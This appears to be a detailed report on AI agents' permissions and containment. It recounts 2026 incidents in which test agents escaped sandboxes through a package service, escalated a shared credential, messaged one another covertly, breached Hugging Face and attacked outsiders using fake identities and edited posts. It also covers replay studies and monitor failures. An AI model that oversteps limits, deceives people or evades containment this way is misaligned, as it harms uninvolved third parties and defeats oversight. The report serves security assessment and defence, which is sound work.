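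When the requests didn't state the limits, more information about the targets, such as who owns a file, didn't reduce misses overall. In a common test with nine models, the miss rate was 58% without the results of the agent's earlier tool calls and 62% with them. When the requests did state the limits, adding those results reduced misses from 9% to 2%. A checker can't use the fact that a file belongs to a colleague unless it has also been told that colleagues' files are off limits.

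With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because of how the product handles refusals. The model refused all 197 requests for a second, more careful decision, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The miss rate alone would therefore suggest a large improvement, but on the prompt injection cases Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

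### Which figures would help a security team

The published figures differ so widely because each is a share of something different.

| Result | What it is a share of | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| People blocked 13.6%, the classifier 89% | Clearly dangerous commands planted in test sessions | Which default to set for staff who approve prompts by habit |
| 6.3% and 2.4% with serious unrequested harm | Sessions that Anthropic's systems had already flagged | Very little without the number of sessions in each mode |
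| The classifier missed 7% | Apollo's synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic had seen | Whether to expect repairs to work on similar new attacks |
| No attack succeeded | 720 attempts using 72 prepared scenarios | Which model to choose for reading untrusted text |
| The classifier missed 17% | 52 real cases of overstepping, at launch | How much to rely on the classifier in ordinary work |
| Auto mode missed 81%, later 54% | Forbidden actions in tasks with unclear limits | What requests and standing instructions need to state |

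The tester study is the most relevant one for a company whose developers already click through prompts or bypass them, and it favours auto mode. It is much less useful to a team deciding whether agents may access production systems, where dangerous actions are more likely to resemble permitted ones and the reviewer may be an engineer who knows the system well. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested people on the ambiguous tasks, so nobody knows whether such an engineer would do better than the classifier.

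The miss rates don't account for how often an agent attempts something dangerous. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's agent proposed 84 forbidden actions and Claude Code's proposed 24. If Codex's checker had missed only 54% of them, as Claude Code's did, about 45 forbidden actions would still have run, compared with 13 in Claude Code. The owner of the files cares about how many tasks end with an unauthorised change, which happened in 54 of 128 tasks with Codex, 24 with Qwen Code and 13 with Claude Code.

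A security team can measure this on its own work by recording the actions its agents propose, having people who know the systems label them, and resubmitting them to the checker without running them, as Yang and colleagues did. They recommend that researchers who report a miss rate also state how they labelled the actions, which limits the requests contained, and what information the checker had about the targets. The team should also report the rate of mistaken blocks, because without it the Opus 5.5 result would look like a success.

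For the most sensitive operations, no published miss rate is low enough to justify relying on the classifier alone. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Anthropic tells users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That advice works only if the reviewer pays more attention than the testers did after 50 prompts. A team that follows it should require a person's approval for only a few kinds of action, and each request should show exactly what will change. Willison would rather not depend on either a person or a classifier to review actions, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if misused.

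## OpenAI's evaluation agents and the one service they could reach

If an agent can't reach anything that matters, nobody has to judge each of its actions. OpenAI relied on this idea in July 2026 when it tested how well its models could break into software. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and could contact only an internal service for installing software. They escaped through that service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

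### The network policy

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI describes how it ran the test in an August 2026 technical report. Each run had its own container with a command line and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connections separately.

Agents that write and run code often need to install software packages, which usually come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI didn't want its sandboxes to contact those registries directly, so it ran a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, inside its research network. Artifactory downloaded packages from outside the network and passed them on, so the agents could install them without direct internet access. OpenAI also expected this to make installations more reliable.

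The network controls were meant to address three risks. An agent might open uncontrolled outbound connections, it might reach a prohibited destination, or OpenAI might be unable to see a model's network activity and attribute it correctly.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". That was true on paper, because the allowlist permitted only one destination, but that destination was a program with internet access.

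### What happened between May and July

The agents had been misusing the package service for weeks before the July tests. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs start using the package service to leave messages for one another and, by 26 May, to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
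| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the service. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity. Responders discover the compromise and take it offline. |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, blocks the flaw it has found and reports it to JFrog. |
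| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads responders to ExploitGym, and they begin stopping the runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
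| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The misuse in May began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete as set. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for another way, the agent tried unsuccessfully to get out through the package service, one of the few tools it had. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a request for it in the service.

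ExploitGym put many agents in a similar position. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through the service. An assessment should therefore check that an agent can do its task with the permissions it has. If it can't, a persistent agent may start testing the limits of those permissions.

Responders opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July and had a rebuilt service running about five and a half hours later, but agents were back on the internet within another 47 hours. Both in late June and after the rebuild, the agents used previously unknown flaws in the permitted service.

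The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in its own sandbox.

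Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but couldn't identify the model behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The link to OpenAI's own agents emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

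OpenAI took 11 days to detect that its agents had escaped, and it did so by detecting a separate attack on its own network. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and became administrators of a research cluster.

### The permitted service as a weak point

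An organisation that lets an agent contact a service also exposes that service to anything the agent can send. Here the agents had no authority to contact the internet, but the package service did, because it had to download packages. The agents got it to make connections for them. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the package service in the role of Hardy's compiler.

OpenAI's rule determined which service the agents could contact but left open much of what they could ask it to do. Installing a package takes a few kinds of request, but a full package service accepts many others, for storing files, managing accounts and extending its own functions. OpenAI restricted the types of request that agents could make only after the compromise in July.

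An assessor should therefore examine a permitted service as carefully as the agent itself. For a package service, this means checking what it can connect to, which of its functions the agents need, and what an attacker would gain by taking it over. Well-known internal software needs this examination even if it has run for years without trouble, because its earlier users were mostly employees installing packages, who had no reason to spend days looking for a way through it.

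A review might still have missed flaws that the service's developers didn't know about, but it could have limited the consequences. If the service had held only packages that staff had loaded in advance and had no route to the internet, taking it over would not by itself have given the agents a way out. The drawback is that staff would have to load every package the agents might need. OpenAI eventually removed the service from this research environment.

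JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) draws a different lesson, that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. JFrog did fix the flaws quickly for all its customers, although those who run their own copy have to install the update themselves. Quick repair matters to other organisations too, since Techzine later reported that attackers were targeting vulnerable copies of the same software. But OpenAI's experience in early July is a poor argument for relying on speed, because OpenAI closed the flaw it knew about within a day and the agents soon found others. JFrog's advice to assume that an agent will find and use any resource it can reach is more useful here.

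### Credentials that many agents share

Many of OpenAI's research runs used the same credential for the package service, so a new sandbox could install software without anyone setting up an account for it. However, every agent with the credential could also exploit any weakness in its permissions.

The credential let agents write files to the service, although they only needed read access to install packages. They did not need to exploit a software flaw to start exchanging messages this way. Under the principle of least privilege, the credential would have been read-only, and agents in separate sandboxes would have had one less way to share what they had learned.

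In late June, agents exploited a flaw that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. From then on, a few agents' actions affected a service that many runs depended on. A shared credential also makes it harder to tell which agent did what, because every request comes from the same account. That undermines the network policy's third aim, which was to attribute network activity.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found ways to use the rebuilt service without it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service, and used it to make a new administrator credential. Ending a run doesn't cancel the credentials its agents have obtained, so somebody has to find and revoke them. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

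The agents also used credentials that OpenAI had never given them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. OpenAI couldn't have revoked these credentials. An assessor should assume that an agent with internet access can use any passwords and keys that other people have carelessly published.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

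OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and also saw internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June, responders found that a test was using the service to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. On 5 July, they found that somebody had taken over the service.

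OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. Responders had identified the messages on 27 June, but that information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

On 5 July, the team took the compromised server offline, revoked credentials, closed the flaw and rebuilt the server. These steps look reasonable as a response to an attack by an outsider, but the attackers were the company's own test agents, and two days later OpenAI resumed the tests that had led to the attack.

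Poor communication may not be the whole explanation. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, concerned that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The emails show that a warning could reach people with the power to act without changing anything. But they were about monitoring in general, so they aren't evidence that the executives knew what agents were doing with the package service.

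It is also unclear why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. They may have thought that attacks were normal for agents in a hacking test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report gives none of the employees' reasoning. That reasoning would be most useful for this decision. OpenAI concludes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but writes "should have" in the shorter summary published the same day.

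### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and at first denied this kind of research run all outbound network access. The longer-term changes in its August plan address different failures.

| What failed | OpenAI's remedy |
|---|---|
| The package service gave agents an indirect route to the internet. | Runs may connect only to approved destinations, and OpenAI is closing indirect routes through shared services and cloud systems. |
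| Agents got out of their sandboxes and took control of the machines underneath. | High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the cluster around it. |
| OpenAI had not found the flaws in the service before its agents did. | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services, and developing tools that use its own models to test for weaknesses regularly. |
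| Monitoring did not detect that agents had broken into Hugging Face. | OpenAI is adding sensors, tripwires and software that monitors the models' reasoning. |
| Staff saw warning signs but let the tests continue or restart. | New rules set out when to escalate a concern, who must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. |

The controls in the first two rows are supposed to work independently, so that an agent that takes over a sandbox or a supporting service still can't get out. This is probably the most important change, because it doesn't require OpenAI to find every flaw first. The agents also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so OpenAI now wants extra protection for the security controls themselves.

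The network plan still makes an exception for a service that supplies stored copies of web content, which high-risk runs may use when a particular task needs it. Other research runs may get live content through the service after a case-by-case review. In May, agents in an unrelated run used OpenAI's earlier web service, along with leaked credentials, to create a repository and run a program on Hugging Face's platform. The new service therefore needs the same scrutiny that the package service should have had. Restricting high-risk runs to stored copies helps, provided the service can't be made to send anything out.

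The plan is weaker on credentials because it has no specific measure for giving each agent its own credential with narrow permissions, although the report lists least privilege and strong authentication among the basics of security. Tighter network rules make a stolen credential less useful but don't reduce what it permits.

OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it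 had learned from this incident, so the estimate doesn't show how well they would detect something new.

An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and the responders found the right cause, but the run continued. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Those responding on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe enough.

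Stopping every run can be difficult even after a company decides to do it. By 23 July, staff had reported that all runs of the research model family involved were shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. OpenAI is developing tools to find and stop runs across the company by agent, task or type of work, and a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

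### Running without production safeguards

OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a refusal is little evidence of whether a model could have done a task. The agents also lacked the instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in Codex. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release.

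A customer's agent might not behave the same way, because these safeguards were missing. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It also found that the Codex reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These results may not hold in less blatant cases. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer let through 93% of forbidden actions when the user's request left the limits unclear.

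They don't excuse the weak containment. OpenAI knew it had removed the refusals and was asking the models to attack software, so it needed a stronger sandbox and closer monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls running the model for days without human monitoring a colossal failure of supervision and procedure. Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

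In May, the agents were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file, so the need to measure hacking ability doesn't explain those events either. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some received rewards for solutions they reached that way. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now also attributes it to models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

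OpenAI could also have monitored the agents during these tests. A classifier that blocks an agent's actions lowers the agent's score, but software that only reads its reasoning and alerts staff does not, unless staff stop the run. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched them on for these evaluations.

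## Internet access in tests at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents had to break through a package service to reach the internet. In two other sets of cybersecurity tests that became public that summer, agents could simply connect to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic had told its agents that they had none, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In both cases, agents attacked people or companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

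### Access granted on purpose

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises), one that AISI already used and one that was new. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

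AISI gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools, and because it wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions of a capable human attacker, who would also have access. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had in its own tests.

Downloading tools requires access to only a few sites, so it doesn't justify opening the whole internet. Realism is harder to reconcile with an allowlist, because every site AISI blocks makes the test less like a real attack.

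AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not separate incidents. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The difference between Mythos 5 and the other models is still large, given that all of them had open internet access.

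### How people stopped the most serious attempt

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

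AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. The last check on what AISI's agent could do was the maintainer, who did not work for AISI and had not agreed to take part in a test.

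### AISI's own explanation

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to agents pursuing a difficult goal persistently, and it lists several faults of its own that contributed:

- In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope.
- No instruction told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.
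- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough.
- Nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation while it ran.

The configuration fault can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The third fault is a version of the outdated allowlist. The permission stayed the same while the agents using it became much more capable, so a reasonable decision became dangerous. An organisation that reviews an agent's permissions only when somebody adds a tool would miss this. It also needs to review them when it switches to a stronger model.

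As AISI stresses, its test conditions don't reflect how the public gets access to these models. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into the related model Fable 5. Like the testers, some of these organisations run the model without those classifiers, so they need their own network limits.

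### A connection that nobody knew about

Anthropic began looking for similar problems on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

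All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security evaluations for Anthropic. The agents had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's computers. In its prompt, Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could search. Because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew.

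Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth incident. The table combines the two accounts.

| Model | What happened | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The agents attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. | None of the four stopped on recognising that the company was real. |
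| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The agent published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | The registry removed the package within about an hour. The agent was preparing another when its session timed out. |
| An internal research model (one run) | The intended target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent searched elsewhere and broke into systems belonging to outsiders. | The agent stopped after it recognised a real company's name. |
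| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run, January) | The agent broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. | Anthropic has not yet studied this run in the same depth. |

The rate of six runs out of 141,006 is hard to interpret because the July disclosure doesn't give the number of runs that had a working internet connection. Agents in sealed environments had no opportunity to attack outsiders, so counting them makes the failure rate look lower. AISI's 10 out of 122 is easier to interpret because AISI deliberately gave its agents access.

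### Why Anthropic found the incidents late

Anthropic identified the first three incidents within a day of starting to look, though the evidence had been in its records for up to three months. Nobody had looked earlier because both companies thought the environments were sealed, and neither had properly checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but usually it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

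The three victim organisations didn't raise the alarm either. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The January incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts that also came from environments with internet access. Staff discovered them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

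Anthropic faced the inventory problem that comes at the start of a security assessment. It didn't know which runs had internet access, so it couldn't select them for review. A record of the intended configuration wouldn't have helped, because it would have listed the environments as sealed. The only reliable way to show that an environment is sealed is to try to open an outside connection from inside it and confirm that the attempt fails.

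AISI, by contrast, knew about the access and was monitoring its network. It detected the activity in three days, but by then the agent had contacted real people.

### What happened when researchers told the model its target was real

During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it was simply mistaken, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

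When an agent's record of its work gets too long, its software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary, but another model made up the results of its tool calls, so nothing it did reached the internet.

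The attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers separately asked the model about its situation, it answered more often than not, after about four clarifications, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A model can therefore describe a limit correctly and still break it while working on a task, so a security team would learn very little by asking an agent whether it understands its permissions.

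Three more Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged that it would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

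The replays began after the agent had already decided on the attack, and the researchers counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. The results therefore don't show how often a model would choose to attack from the start. Järviniemi and colleagues studied this question separately with 100 simulated security challenges, in which agents had already failed to solve the task by the intended route. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though its reasoning usually described the tool results as fabricated, which makes its figure hard to interpret. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four models.

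When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Newer Claude models mostly cited the scope of the task or the harm an attack would do. So for a model like Mythos 5, blocking the connection is likely to be more effective than explaining why it shouldn't connect.

### How far a written limit helps

The 16 clarifications gave the model facts about its target but did not directly forbid the attack. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays (12%). The explicit prohibition helped a great deal, and AISI should have included one in the original test. But with so few replays, the true rate of continuing could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

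The prohibition was in the agent's summary of its own work, next to a plan for the attack. The agent might be more likely to obey an instruction from the user or in the system prompt, where developers would normally put it.

Anthropic replayed the incident with the malicious package to test a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the agent should not interact with any others. The message's effect depended on how recently the agent had received it.

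| Turns the model had taken since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5's run contained nearly 1,900 actions. If a reminder loses more than half its effect in three turns, a sentence at the start of such a run may have little influence by the end. This is an extrapolation, because Anthropic inserted the reminders near harmful actions, after the agent had settled on its plan. A limit in the original prompt might have kept the agent from forming that plan.

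Anthropic also varied the evidence about whether the environment was real. When it added signs of a real system just before the agent committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the agent's reasoning acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took the harmful step stayed at about 45%. Only a tool result stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet stopped the agent from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

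This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that 16 clarifications changed nothing. But Anthropic replayed a different attack, from an earlier stage, and put its statement in the newest tool result instead of in a summary. Both teams' results suggest that the wording and position of a limit matter, but few organisations will be able to test both for every task.

Uppala's experiments, in which written allowlists helped some models far more than others, support the same conclusion. A network rule works the same way from the agent's first action to its last, as long as the agent can't change the rule or find another route.

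Letting the agent give up may help more than adding another prohibition. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised the model that it would not be penalised for using it. In replays that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. It gave up within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real.

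### Whether the test set-up or the model was at fault

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Much supports this description. Anthropic had told Claude something false about the network, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so such details were not clear proof that a target was real. The prompts also didn't state which systems were in scope. None of the four incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

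This reading is questionable because it relied on the models' own account of what they believed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the incident, the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently when a task depended on the answer.

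By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment to attribute the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. One case had seemed reassuring because the research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

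Anthropic's view of the AISI incident developed similarly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's first response, a call for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe.

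The replays are good evidence that accurate information about the network would not have prevented the harm, at least with Mythos 5 once an attack was under way. This suggests that the set-up was not the only fault. The model does not seem to have been the only fault either, because newer models behave better but are still far from safe enough for open internet access. In Anthropic's simulation of a challenge whose only solution lay out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor AISI can rule out that newer models behave better in simulations partly because they recognise them.

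It therefore seems that the models were willing to do harm and the set-up gave them the opportunity. An organisation using somebody else's model can't retrain it, but does control the network.

It is less certain how much this applies outside hacking tests. These agents were told to break into something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. But OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their network limits while working on a spreadsheet, so agents can do this without being told to attack anything.

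### The new rules for network access

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it says that by 1 October it had made its three promised changes (tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations) and could resume most testing. It has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and sets out what it now asks of outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

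| Weakness | AISI's remedy | Anthropic's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the whole internet. | Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer network controls limit it. | The only outside connection by default is to the model itself, and testers verify this before every evaluation. |
| Nobody was watching the runs. | Live monitoring can flag or block actions that are out of scope. | A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it violates the scope. |
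| Nobody had told the agents where to stop. | Evaluations must assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and limit in advance what it can do. | Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. |
| Some agents couldn't complete their task as intended. | Additional checks confirm that the intended solution works. | Testers confirm that the challenge is solvable before they run it. |

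Anthropic also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, but a claim becomes false and may mislead the agent about what is real.

Before the main runs, testers should have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. This is sensible because Anthropic's review of recent internal evaluations found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

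Anthropic checked its current monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth, and the results differed by monitor. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour. Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic had hidden the agent's messages from the auto mode classifier to prevent this kind of error. OpenAI plans to rely heavily on monitoring its models' reasoning, which could have the same weakness.

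Banning internet access is simple when an evaluation doesn't need it. For evaluations that do, Anthropic says it will work with the testers to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

An allowlist of sites would not be enough for these evaluations. Both attacks by Mythos 5 went through public services where developers download code and anyone with an account can publish it. If AISI had permitted only the sites its agents needed for tools, GitHub might well have been on the list. A stricter rule would let agents download from those sites but not publish to them, much as a read-only credential would have limited OpenAI's agents. Under that rule, AISI would learn less about what an attacker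 with full access could do, unless it built simulated copies of those services for the agents to attack.

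## Official guidance and inquiries on agents' permissions

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic rewrote the rules for their own agents. Government agencies have published a good deal of advice on agents' permissions that other organisations can use. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and much is still in draft. The European Commission, which can investigate and fine AI companies, has begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

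### Why an agent needs its own identity

Suppose Maria, who works in sales, lets the office agent use her account, and the account sends a contract to a stranger. The mail log shows only that Maria's account sent it. She may have written the message herself or told the agent to send it, or the agent may have followed a planted instruction without her knowledge. The security team also can't cut off the agent's access without blocking Maria's account, which would stop her from working.

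A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Sharing one has the same problem on a larger scale, as OpenAI found with the credential its test agents shared. If agents in five departments use one account, changing the password stops the agents in all five.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that sharing one's own credentials with agents has quickly become common. NIST considers this an old mistake that people are now repeating with agents. The post says it is especially serious for payments and health records, where an organisation may have to prove who did what.

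### Separate identities, narrow credentials and recorded delegation

NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Maria's company could then cancel the agent's credentials without interrupting her work.

The credentials should also expire quickly and permit little. Many agents carry an API key, a fixed string that gives anyone who has it broad access to a service, and people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends tokens that are short-lived, work with only one service and cover only what the task needs. Two existing standards go further:

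- With Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the agent signs each request with a private key that it never sends. A thief who has only the token can't use it.
- With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent's software requests permission for a specific action. It could ask to change one named contract, for example, where a scope such as files:write might cover all of them.

Finally, the system should record that the agent acts for Maria and with which permissions. The log would then show that the office agent sent the contract on Maria's authority. If the agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the record should go with the work, and the second agent should receive only the authority it needs. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry this information from one agent to the next.

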